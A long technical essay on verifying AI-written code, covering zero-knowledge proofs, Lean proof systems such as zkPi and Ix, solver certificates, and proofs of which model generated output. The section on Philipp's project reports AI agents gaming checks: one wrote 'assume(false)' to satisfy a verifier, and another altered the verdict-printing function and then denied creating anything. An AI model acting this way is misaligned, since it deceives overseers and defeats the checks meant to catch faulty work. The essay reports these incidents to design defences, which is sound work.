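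If a circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, it would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most about 2⁻¹³⁰, so retrying would not help. The attack tolerates this error rate, since a circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time. A parser that mishandles 1% of its messages, however, might be useless or dangerous.

The conclusion that either circuit breaks a key comes from ordinary calculation, not from the proofs. The full attack repeats the addition 28 times, using 196,608 extra gates each time to look up values in a table. This gives about 81 million gates for the first circuit and 64 million for the second, which the paper rounds up to 90 and 70 million. The attack also needs 16 more qubits. The claim that it would take minutes on fewer than half a million physical qubits depends on assumptions about future hardware.

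SP1's usual proofs are not zero-knowledge, so Babbush and colleagues converted them to Groth16 proofs, which are. They point out that Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge a proof.

It took less than that to forge one. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm produced a proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates at all. Google's original verification code accepted it. SP1 worked correctly, but the guest had two bugs:

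- **An unchecked number.** Each operation in the circuit has a number from 0 to 17 for its type. The guest did not check this range, and used the number first to choose which counter to increase and then to choose which operation to perform. A number outside the range made it skip the counter and still perform the operation, so nearly six million gates went uncounted.
- **A reused qubit.** A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The guest allowed all three to be the same qubit, which always sets that qubit to 0. A real quantum circuit can't erase information in this way, and being able to do so made the design much easier.

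Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. The post's author suspects that the guest skipped the safety checks to reduce the computation needed for proving. He found the bugs only because Google had published the simulator's code, which is a good reason to publish a checker even when what it checks is secret.

The checker has to treat AI-written code under test as hostile. If the operator compiles parse.c into the same program as the test runner without isolating them, the parser can write into the runner's memory and replace the expected answers. An interpreter that confines the parser to its own memory prevents this, as long as the interpreter's bounds checks stay on.

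The secret lasted about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria, worked out similarly efficient circuits from the group's earlier papers. Gidney, who worked on the Google designs, now thinks the team should have published them openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, reveals that a solution exists, and shows criminals whom to threaten. These objections are weaker for a company that proves its hidden parser passed a test suite, since everyone already knows working parsers exist.

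## Proving that code meets a formal specification

A formal proof about a parser covers every message, while random tests can miss the one length at which the parser writes past its buffer. The proof can also use any fact about the code that its author can establish, so it can succeed on correct code for which an analyser raises a false alarm.

### Code that comes with its own proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents proof-carrying code for programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, the part with unrestricted access to the machine. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy. A producer ships its binary with a formal proof that the machine code obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the binary. The check needs neither cryptography nor a trusted third party.

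Their examples were packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application wants. Loading a filter and checking its proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the kernel had to do it only once. The filter then ran at full speed because its memory accesses didn't have to be checked as it ran.

The proof is about the machine code, so the recipient doesn't have to trust a compiler. If someone alters the binary in transit, the proof is no longer valid, unless the altered version also obeys the policy.

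Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy because the checker only has to confirm that each step uses its rule correctly. The code's producer finds the proof, which makes sense because the producer knows why the code works. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* compares this with a sandbox, which confines a program while it runs. A sandbox can halt a program that misbehaves, but it can't show that the program computes the right answer.

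### The buffer rule as a theorem

In Lean, a simplified model of parse.c and the theorem about its buffer could look like this:

```lean
def parseWrites (mem : Nat → UInt8) : List Nat :=
  let n := (mem 0).toNat * 256 + (mem 1).toNat
  if n > 256 then [] else List.range n

theorem writes_stay_in_buffer (mem : Nat → UInt8) :
    ∀ i ∈ parseWrites mem, i < 256
```

Here `mem` gives the byte at each address from the start of the message onwards, including addresses beyond its end. `parseWrites` lists the buffer positions that `memcpy` writes to. The list is empty if the parser rejects the message, and otherwise runs from 0 to n − 1. The theorem is that every position in the list is below 256, whatever the memory contains.

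The proof has two cases. If n is greater than 256, the list is empty and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, every position i in the list is less than n, and n is at most 256, so i is less than 256.

If the agent had left out the length check, the model would have no `if`. A message that starts with two bytes of value 255 would then give n = 65,535, and the theorem would be false. The faulty line `buf[n] = 0` would add position n to the list, and the theorem would fail at n = 256, which the tests in the earlier example missed.

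The customer has to read the theorem and the definition, then run Lean on the proof. The definition is the weaker point, because a person or an agent translated parse.c into Lean by hand, possibly with mistakes. A stricter method is to define the rules of C in Lean and treat the text of parse.c as data, so that the theorem refers to the file itself. The customer can then hash that text and compare the result with h. Under strict C rules, the theorem would also need to assume that the message is as long as its length field indicates, because reading past the end is undefined behaviour.

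The customer should also look at the proof's *axioms*, the statements it assumes without proof. Lean lets an author fill a gap with `sorry`, which makes Lean accept the missing part on trust and issue a warning. An agent could also declare a false axiom and use it to prove anything.

A customer also has to trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. The Lean project lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself (Lean, 2026), so a cautious customer can check the same proof with two of them.

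### What a cryptographic layer adds

A customer who already has the model and its Lean proof would gain little from a cryptographic proof that Lean accepted this theorem, because checking a Lean proof this small takes an instant. The cryptographic proof would take the operator far more computation to produce, and the customer would have to trust a cryptographic proof system as well as the Lean checker.

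The cryptography is useful if the operator wants to keep something secret. Even when the binary is public, its safety proof can reveal a lot, because proofs about programs rely on *invariants*, facts that remain true at each step of a run. Invariants often explain how the program works. A cryptographic proof can hide them and show only that a valid safety proof exists.

A succinct proof can also shorten the check. A formal proof about a large program can take up gigabytes, and the recipient might be a phone or a smart contract. The succinct proof stays small however long the formal proof is.

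The most direct method is to run an ordinary proof checker as a zkVM guest, which proves the safety claim from the table above. Pi Squared's *Benchmarking of π² ZK Metamath checkers* tested the checking part in several zkVMs. Metamath is a proof language whose checker does little more than substitute symbols and compare the results, so the guest program is small. Lean's checker is more complicated, and researchers have built dedicated proof systems for it instead.

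### zkPi: checking a Lean proof in zero knowledge

*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presented the first succinct zero-knowledge proofs for Lean theorems. The system uses Lean's representation of proofs, in which a theorem becomes a *type* and its proof becomes a *term*, an expression in a small programming language. The proof is valid if the term has that type.

For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns them in the opposite order. Its input type is "A and B" and its output type is "B and A", so checking the theorem means checking that the function has this type.

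A type checker works through inference rules. One rule says that if f takes a number and returns a number, and a is a number, then f(a) is a number. To show that f(g(a)) is a number, the checker needs five steps, leaving out two trivial ones:

| Step | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f takes a number and returns a number | given |
| 2 | g takes a number and returns a number | given |
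| 3 | a is a number | given |
| 4 | g(a) is a number | steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | f(g(a)) is a number | steps 1 and 4 |

Lean's kernel finds these steps by calling itself on smaller and smaller parts of the term. A *circuit* is a fixed set of equations and can't skip unneeded parts, so a straightforward translation of this procedure into a circuit grows exponentially with the depth of the calls.

Laufer and colleagues therefore have the prover do the search outside the circuit and supply the whole tree of steps as a private input. The circuit checks, one step at a time, that each step follows from the steps it refers to. A step used in several parts of the proof appears only once. The tree and the terms are stored in read-only tables, which take less computation to check than memory that changes.

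Each step requires 1,638 constraints because the circuit has to include the checks for every rule, whichever one the step uses. The proof that "a and b" is equivalent to "b and a" has 300 steps after simplification, so the steps account for about 490,000 of its 539,000 constraints.

| Theorem | Constraints | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "a and b" is equivalent to "b and a" | 0.5 million | 23 seconds |
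| Pigeonhole principle | 4.3 million | 4 minutes |
| A function removes duplicates from a list | 24 million | 25 minutes |
| Insertion sort | 49 million | 49 minutes |

Every proof was 240 bytes long. Compiling the circuit for insertion sort took almost five additional hours, though the prover can reuse a circuit for any theorem that fits in it. The last two rows cover textbook programs of a few lines each, so proving a theorem about the actual text of parse.c, with the rules of C included, could well take longer.

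Laufer and colleagues also sampled 2,000 existing theorems, half from Lean's standard library (stdlib) and half from mathlib, a large community library of mathematics. They proved 57.9% of the stdlib sample and 14.1% of the mathlib sample, and no successful proof took more than about 4.5 minutes. Each attempt had a limit of 30 minutes on a machine with 8 cores and 64 GB of memory, and setup used most of that time.

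Most of the failures came from proofs that were too large. zkPi ran out of memory on more than half of the mathlib theorems, and another fifth used *quotient types*, a feature of Lean that zkPi doesn't support. The proofs were large partly because zkPi proved every theorem from first principles, including the lemmas it depends on. Lean's kernel checks each lemma once and then relies on it. The prover can do the same in zkPi by declaring a lemma as an axiom, but this makes the lemma public.

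The style of the Lean proof also affects the number of steps. Laufer and colleagues proved a simple fact about true and false values in 4,060 steps with `simp`, a Lean command that simplifies expressions automatically. A proof of the same fact without `simp` took 741. An AI agent that has to satisfy only Lean's kernel has no reason to prefer the shorter proof, so an operator who plans to prove it in zkPi should ask for a short one.

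zkPi reveals the theorem, its axioms, the inductive types it uses (types such as lists and natural numbers that a program defines by listing how to build their values), and upper limits on the number of steps. An operator whose secret program defines its own types would therefore expose those definitions.

### Hiding the program as well as the proof

In the duplicate-removal example, zkPi hides the function itself. The theorem's type requires a function that, for any list, returns a list with the same values and no repeats. The secret term contains the function and the proof that it meets this requirement.

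This establishes that the prover knows some correct function, but not that the prover delivered it. An operator could prove the claim with a slow, simple function and ship a fast, broken one. Making the binary public solves this, because the theorem can then name that exact binary and only the proof has to be secret. Laufer and colleagues have this use in mind for commercial software. A user would download the program, the safety theorem and the 240-byte proof, and check the proof before running the program.

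If the program must stay secret, the proof needs a commitment to it, such as the hash h, which the customer can compare with the hash in a compilation proof. Proving in Lean that a secret file has a given hash would add many steps to the tree, so a zkVM guest that computes the hash itself seems the better choice.

### Ix

*Ix*, a platform from a group called Argument Computer, has larger ambitions for Lean. It works in three stages:

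1. A compiler turns Lean programs and proofs into a compact format called ixon, in which a hash identifies each definition. Renaming a variable doesn't change the hash.
2. IxVM, a type checker, checks the ixon data. Its developers wrote it in Aiur, a small language that they compile to STARK equations.
3. The prover proves that IxVM accepted the data. To shrink the result further, it would prove that it had verified this proof, using Groth16.

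The developers say they aim for a certificate of about one kilobyte that anyone can verify in under 100 milliseconds, however large the original proof is. As an example, they propose a single certificate covering all of mathlib, which is about two million lines. They also expect software makers to attach such certificates to binaries, to show either that a binary has a safety property or that a compiler built it correctly.

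These are plans, and in November 2026 the developers still described the software as "pre-alpha" and warned that it "should not be used for any purpose". They had documented commands for producing proofs but listed IxVM as not yet released. Their main planned demonstration, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in the margin of a book, can't be made until mathematicians finish proving the theorem in Lean.

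Two parts of Ix have their own correctness theorems. One is a separate kernel that runs on an ordinary computer and takes ixon data as input. By its theorem, if the kernel accepts a collection of definitions, nobody can derive a contradiction from them. The other is the compiler from Lean to ixon. Neither theorem covers IxVM, the checker whose runs Ix proves cryptographically, so if a bug made IxVM accept a false theorem, the certificate would still verify. For now, a customer who has the Lean proof would get more assurance from running the separate kernel directly.

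The project's front page gives no measurements and refers readers to a dashboard. In a proposed code change in June, the developer samuelburnham (2026) listed the definitions and theorems the project uses to benchmark proving. They include the function that joins two strings and the theorems that a + b = b + a for natural numbers and that a prime number is at least 2. He chose them because they were small enough for a machine with 128 GB of memory. An attempt to prove a theorem about cutting a slice out of two joined lists had run out of memory before proving began. By November, the developers were using that theorem as their example for proving on a graphics card, so memory use has probably fallen, but they didn't report how long the proof took.

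### Proofs that no bad input exists

Many verification tools avoid writing long proofs by turning the question into a formula and giving it to a solver. A *SAT solver* looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula. An *SMT solver* such as Z3 also handles numbers, arrays and other data. To check the buffer rule, the tool asks for a message that breaks it, meaning a length n that passes the check and a position i that `memcpy` writes to outside the buffer:

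- i + 1 ≤ n, because the copy writes only positions below n;
- n ≤ 256, because the message passed the length check;
- 256 ≤ i, because the position lies outside the buffer.

If the solver finds such values, it has found a bug, and anyone can test them. If it answers "unsatisfiable", the code is safe, but there are no values to test, so the solver needs to supply a proof. In this case, adding up the left sides and the right sides of the three inequalities gives i + 1 + n + 256 ≤ n + 256 + i, which simplifies to the false statement 1 ≤ 0. The proof is the list of multipliers used in the sum, here 1, 1 and 1, and a checker only needs to add the three inequalities.

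For formulas whose variables are only true or false, the usual proof that no values satisfy the formula is a *resolution* proof. One step derives x from "x or y" and "x or not y", and another derives "not x" from "not x or y" and "not x or not y". These results contradict each other, so no values of x and y satisfy all four conditions.

ZKUNSAT (2022) proves in zero knowledge that the prover knows a resolution proof for a public formula. ZKSMT (2023) extends this to SMT formulas. Both need the verifier to exchange messages with the prover, and their proofs aren't succinct.

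Laufer and colleagues compared ZKUNSAT with zkPi on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share one. ZKUNSAT was faster for any fixed number of pigeons, but each of its formulas covers only one number, and the resolution proofs grow exponentially with that number. zkPi proved the principle for every number at once in about four minutes. Similarly, a solver can quickly check a fixed number of iterations of a program's loop, but a proof by induction covers any number of iterations.

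ZKUNSAT and ZKSMT keep the proof secret but publish the formula. In the formula above, the line n ≤ 256 comes from the code of parse.c, so publishing it reveals how the parser checks lengths. These systems suit an operator who wants to hide its reasoning about code that the customer may see.

### Model checking with a secret system

Berrang and colleagues' zero-knowledge model checking hides the system instead. The prover publishes a commitment to the system, so it cannot swap in a different one later.

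The public certificate is the ranking function, which in their example of a network connection limits how much waiting can still follow. For an attempt that follows k failed ones, with d units left to wait, the function gives the number

513 − 256k + d

| Attempt | Longest wait | Highest value at the start | Value when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (k = 0) | 63 | 576 | 513 |
| Second (k = 1) | 127 | 384 | 257 |
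| Third (k = 2) | 255 | 256 | 1 |

Within an attempt, the number falls by 1 with each unit of waiting. It also falls between attempts, from 513 to at most 384 and from 257 to at most 256. The number is 0 when the system connects or gives up. A whole number can't fall forever without going below zero, so the system can't wait forever.

In this example, the ranking function reveals that the system makes at most three attempts, because it rules out waiting after three failures, but not that the first wait is at most 63, since its values would also fall if that limit were 255. Another ranking function might reveal much more, and in the worst case the specification or the certificate could determine the whole system. Berrang and colleagues say that preventing this systematically is an open problem.

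They prove the link between the public function and the secret system in two ways. In the *explicit* method, the prover and verifier list every imaginable step that would break the rule, such as one that leaves the remaining wait unchanged. The prover commits to a polynomial that equals 1 at each real step of the system and 0 at every other step, then proves that it is 0 at every forbidden step. The proof is two elements of an elliptic-curve group, but the work grows with the square of the number of states.

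The *symbolic* method describes the system by inequalities, like the three lines about parse.c. Some come from the secret system and the others from the public specification and ranking function. For each way a step could break the rule, the prover must show that the inequalities contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, there are always multipliers that combine contradictory linear inequalities into a false statement such as 1 ≤ 0. The prover commits to the secret inequalities and the multipliers and proves in zero knowledge that the combination gives such a statement.

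The number of states limited the explicit method to about 2¹² in two hours, but it hardly affects the symbolic one. What matters there is the number of cases to prove:

| System | States | Cases | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a network address, short waits | about 3,600 | 2,847 | 25 min | 3 min |
| The same, much longer waits | about 2 million | 2,847 | 25 min | 3 min |
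| Scheduler for four processes | about 300 | 13,746 | 68 min | 8 min |
| Scheduler for five processes | about 1,200 | 38,427 | out of memory | – |

The explicit method took 33 minutes to list the forbidden steps for the five-process scheduler, then 12 seconds to produce the proof. It is faster than the symbolic method for small systems. It also accepts any kind of step, whereas the symbolic method requires every rule to be a linear inequality.

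The commitment fixes a model of the system but doesn't show that the program the operator runs follows it. For parse.c, the operator would need a further proof connecting the inequalities to the source file.

### Letting AI write the proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving that code meets a formal specification was the work of writing the proofs. AI agents can now do much of that work. According to a June 2026 Lean talk, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. The translation passed zlib's test suite, and the AI proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for every file and every compression level.

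A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, given a matching decompressor. The theorem also doesn't require that other programs can read the compressed files, so the tests have to check this. And it covers the Lean version, not the C code that most computers run.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), by Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, describes a larger project. His AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. No person reviewed the code or the proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, while other agents searched them for counterexamples.

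Philipp's agents built programs that check solvers' answers. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into formulas, and accepts the program if Z3 reports that each formula is unsatisfiable. A bug in Z3 can therefore make Verus accept a faulty program. The agents modified Z3 to write a certificate each time it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable. For the three inequalities about parse.c, the certificate would be the list of multipliers. Two separate checkers, one from Isabelle and one in Rust, then examine the certificate.

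Philipp tested this on 3,726 formulas from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and a separate method for bit-level arithmetic covered the other 16. Certifying the formulas took about as long as verifying the packages with Verus. All 20 packages came from the project or its author, so the results don't show how well the method would work on other people's code. The project also found errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

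The checkers held up well, but the agents tested their own work poorly. For one parser, the agents' tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately inserted errors, three of which could have led to false results. Four of six reviews of the rules for translating Verus programs into formulas found faults, although the agents' validation had reported complete success each time. One reviewer made the system certify a false result by using a name that two of its programs read differently.

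Some failures looked more deliberate. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to satisfy the verifier by writing `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to assume something impossible and so lets it prove anything. When he set agents to attack his own system, one altered the function that prints the verdict and reported that it had created nothing.

Philipp's defences are practical for an operator to copy. The agents that write the code can't edit a specification after its review. A list records every assumption and every unverified part, and a tool compares the list with the code. A separate agent rebuilds everything and repeats the checks before accepting any work. However, all seven deliberately empty tests initially passed, and the fixes are known to stop only the attacks that Philipp tried. The tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent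 could deliberately disable them.

### What is left for people to do

Philipp's agents produced more than 130,000 lines that nobody reviewed, but people still had to decide whether the specifications were right. Succinct, the company behind SP1, divided the work similarly. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude wrote Lean proofs for the mathematics in a technical paper, and staff reviewed the theorem statements. They found this easier with a document that showed each Lean statement next to its English version. The exercise also revealed that one protocol provides a weaker form of zero-knowledge than stated in the technical paper.

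For the simplified model of parse.c, a reviewer needs to read only the five lines of the definition and theorem above. A functional specification would add the byte order and every rule for rejecting a message. The amount to read grows with the number of things the code must do, but no longer with the length of the proof.

Proofs that are easy to produce help the operator more than the customer if the customer can't see them. A customer can search a public proof for `sorry` or a suspicious axiom, but with a secret proof it has to rely on the statement that the cryptographic proof establishes. zkPi makes the list of axioms a public input, so an agent that assumed something false would have to disclose the assumption. A zkVM guest that runs a proof checker should also publish every axiom, along with the specification and the hash of the source, and reject proofs with gaps.

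## Proving which model wrote the code

A proof that parse.c meets its specification holds no matter who wrote the file, but some customers also need to know which model wrote it. A bank may have tested and approved only one model, while the operator could save money by calling a cheaper one. According to Infobae, Anthropic also suggests proving that a particular model carried out a security analysis. A customer who relies on a model's review of parse.c could ask for such a proof.

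Only the party that runs the model can produce a proof of which model wrote the code. If the agent calls a commercial service, that service has to produce the proof, and the agent's operator can only pass it on.

### What a proof of inference states

*Inference* means running a trained model to get an answer. For one reply, the statement in *Sable* has five public parts:

- a commitment to the model's weights;
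- the sampling rule, which consists of the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply;
- the prompt;
- the reply;
- a random number that the client chose.

The statement is true if the model with the committed weights, applied to this prompt under this sampling rule, gives exactly this reply. The *temperature* sets how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, it draws tokens at random, and a provider that controlled the draw could steer the reply. Sable therefore gets its randomness by hashing the client's number with the commitment, the prompt and the sampling rule.

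The statement being proved must also cover where the reply ends, because otherwise a truncated reply would pass as complete. According to *Sable*, FlashProve does not check this. An operator could therefore cut the model's output just before an edit that adds the length check to parse.c, and the proof would still verify.

A customer checking a service must get the commitment from someone else, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment for a model with public weights. For a closed model, the customer depends on the developer or an auditor to confirm which model the commitment belongs to.

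The prover can run the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass instead of repeating the generation token by token. This gives the same scores because a language model's computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The pass includes the prompt, so a proof for a 100-token reply to a 3,000-token prompt covers 3,099 positions (the last token of the reply is never an input to the model).

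### How the proof works

The provider first commits to the weights, once per model, using an extended table and a Merkle tree as in the squaring example at the start.

Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. One entry might be 3·2 + 5·4 + 1·6 + 2·1 = 34, where 3, 5, 1 and 2 are weights and 2, 4, 6 and 1 are the layer's inputs. The *sumcheck* protocol lets a verifier check this sum without doing all the multiplications. The arithmetic again wraps at 97.

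1. The prover draws a straight line from each number in the first half of a list to its partner in the second half. The weights become 3 − 2x and 5 − 3x, and the inputs become 2 + 4x and 4 − 3x. It multiplies them, adds the products and sends g(x) = x² − 19x + 26.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 26 + 8 = 34 and sends a random number, say 10.
3. Putting x = 10 into the lines gives two shorter lists, (80, 72) and (42, 71). The claim is now that their products add up to g(10), which is 33.
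4. A second round of the same kind, with the random number 5, leaves one number on each side, 40 and 90. The verifier multiplies them and compares the result, 11, with the second polynomial.

The number 40 is a known mixture of the four weights, so the prover opens it against the commitment. The number 90 is a mixture of the inputs, which came from the previous layer, so it becomes a claim about that layer. The prover repeats this layer by layer, from the reply back to the prompt.

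A prover that claimed 35 would have to send a different polynomial in step 1, and that polynomial could agree with the true one at no more than 2 of the 97 points. Sable draws its random numbers from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of 32,768 products takes 15 rounds.

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions that are not sums of products, such as exponentials. Equations for these would be long, so the prover uses a *lookup*, which shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct answers. Suppose the table holds 1, 4 and 9, and the model used 4, 9 and 4. The prover reports how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks at a random Z that

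1/(Z−4) + 1/(Z−9) + 1/(Z−4) = 2/(Z−4) + 1/(Z−9)

If the model had used 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z−5) and nothing on the right would cancel it. But 97 copies of the wrong entry would add up to 97/(Z−5), which is zero in this field, and the check would pass. Real systems such as Sable face this problem too. A run of 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups in a field of about 2 billion numbers, so Sable checks them in groups of at most about 1 billion.

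Wrapping can also make a wrong matrix product look right. Sable avoids this by limiting weights and inputs to 8-bit integers, so no sum in these products reaches the field size.

### What counts as the same model

A proof needs one exact function, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with an integer version. This is a form of *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Ordinary services also quantise, but they usually keep floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. The result then depends on the order of the additions and on which other requests the GPU handles at the same time.

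The integer version of a model behaves much like the original, but not identically. In *Sable*, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with public weights, chose the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary 8-bit version. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another, and it has no published results on knowledge or mathematics tests.

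If 6.8% of positions differ and the differences are independent, a 100-token function has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of coming out identical. The chance should be higher for code, which is more predictable than most text. Still, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

A provider therefore has to serve the integer model from the start, because it can't write parse.c with its usual floating-point model and prove it afterwards with the integer one. That seems feasible, since Sable's integer model generated text as fast as an 8-bit floating-point version for single requests and at 79% of its speed for 32 simultaneous requests. But a customer's security tests of the floating-point model don't cover the integer model used in the proof.

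FlashProve also has a looser setting, which accepts tokens that were not the top choice if they fall within configured limits. Ticong notes that passing this check does not establish how the text was generated. A person could edit a reply by hand and still stay within the limits.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 17 billion of 400 billion. FlashProve works only with models of this type and handles at most 1,024 tokens of text. At 2.4 KB, parse.c alone would probably take up more than half of that limit.

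Help Net Security gives these figures for one H100, a data-centre GPU:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | about 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one |
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Overhead per GPU | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

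The speed counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. By default, a proof checks only the generated token that follows the window. According to Ticong, Anthropic also tested checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed.

The speed also depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different scheme that shares the model's name, reports that FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. That is only 17 tokens per second, presumably because the request ran alone.

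The 72-fold overhead compares different versions of the model. FlashProve proved an integer version of a third party's 4-bit release, while the baseline ran the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used inference program. Song adds that the baseline timed *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. GPUs read many tokens at once, so prefill is much faster per token than writing, and the overhead would be lower if measured against writing the same text.

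Even so, FlashProve is much faster than VerInf, an earlier system that Anthropic reports took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. But FlashProve is an unmaintained research project, and Anthropic has not announced plans to add it to its commercial services, so customers can't yet get such a proof for code that Claude wrote.

### Other provers

| System | Model tested | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
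|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens/s | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 tokens/s | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 2.9 and 1.4 tokens/s | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s for one proof | 8 MiB | – |

The systems ran on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's model is the largest, but it uses only about half as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B. *Sable* calculates that the two provers take about the same time per parameter used.

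Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, produces proofs that cover the whole reply, including random sampling and the stopping rule, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so Sable suits only models with public weights. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also prove every token of a reply. They report up to 1,855 tokens per minute when several machines share the work. The models they tested are much smaller than those that write production code. Six of the ten authors work at Lagrange Labs, a company in this field, though a leading security conference accepted the paper.

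FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the floating-point computation that the provider ran, so its result applies to the deployed model. The measurement in the table comes from a faster version running on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge.

A company called Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, but according to Infobae, it has not published its code.

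### A session of two million tokens

Suppose an agent generated two million tokens while building a large project. Proving the tokens at 110 per second would take about five hours on one H100. They fill 1,953 windows of 1,024 tokens, and the proofs for those windows total 37 GB.

Checking those proofs one at a time would take more than nine hours. Using 24 threads on one proof barely speeds up the check, so the customer should check 24 proofs at once, one per thread. If the machine has enough memory, that takes about half an hour.

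The estimate assumes the integer model, top-choice tokens and full batches. It also assumes that every window holds only generated tokens, and this assumption matters most. An agent's prompt contains its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps, and the proof has to cover all of that. The table applies the same speed and the same proof size per 1,024 tokens to other cases:

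| What the proofs cover | Tokens to prove | Time on one H100 | Proof data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens only | 2 million | 5 hours | 37 GB |
| Windows that are half prompt | 4 million | 10 hours | 73 GB |
| 4,000 calls, each with a 50,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply | 202 million | 21 days | 3.7 TB |
| One generated token per window (the default setting) | 2 billion | 215 days | 38 TB |

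The third row is closest to how coding agents work, but FlashProve cannot prove it because the prompts are about 50 times too long. The row also leaves out the extra proving work that longer texts require. The work in *attention*, the step where a model relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384, the same total length.

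Much of the third row is repetition. If each call only adds to the end of the same conversation, the prompts overlap, and one pass over the final transcript computes the scores for every reply in it. The statement would then have to mark which tokens the model generated and which came from tools or files. If those other tokens add up to six million, the prover would have to cover eight million in total, about 20 hours at FlashProve's speed, not counting the extra work for attention. Sable's measurements suggest that in conversations of 200,000 tokens, attention would make each token six or seven times as much work to prove as in a text of 16,384 tokens. Agents that shorten or rewrite their history lose the overlap, so each rewrite requires a new pass.

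### What stays unproved in an agent session

An operator could paste a human-written parse.c into the prompt and tell the model to repeat it exactly. The proof that the model generated those tokens would still be valid. The customer or its auditor therefore has to read the prompt, including any hidden instructions from the provider.

The proof also takes the prompt as given. As with tool results, the operator could have made up the text of a file in the prompt. The customer can catch an invented file by hashing that part of the prompt and comparing the result with the hash of the file in its own repository. For a web page or a test log, the customer needs a separate proof from the operator, such as a receipt for the test run.

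Selection is harder to detect. An operator can run the agent a hundred times with slightly different prompts and deliver only the version it likes. If the model forgets the length check once in a hundred attempts, a dishonest operator can deliver that attempt with a valid proof. Fixing the prompt and the random number in advance prevents this, which is practical for a single question but hard for a session with thousands of calls.

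Developers also edit generated code. If someone renames one variable in parse.c after the session, the file's hash no longer matches that of the file the model's responses produce. The operator can deliver the edits as a separate patch, so the customer knows which lines came from a person. The proof does not cover those lines, and it does not show that the rest of the code is good.

### Cheaper evidence for the same claim

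An auditor who has the weights can re-run some of the model calls and compare the results. The main obstacle is that floating-point results differ between machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that these differences come from rounding decisions, which software that simulates the GPU can reproduce exactly.

If an operator used a cheaper model for 1% of the 4,000 calls, re-running 300 random calls would catch it about 95% of the time. If the operator tampered only with the call that wrote the length check, the same audit would catch it 7.5% of the time. Sampling therefore suits a customer who worries about a provider saving money, but one who fears sabotage should have the auditor re-run every call that touched parse.c.

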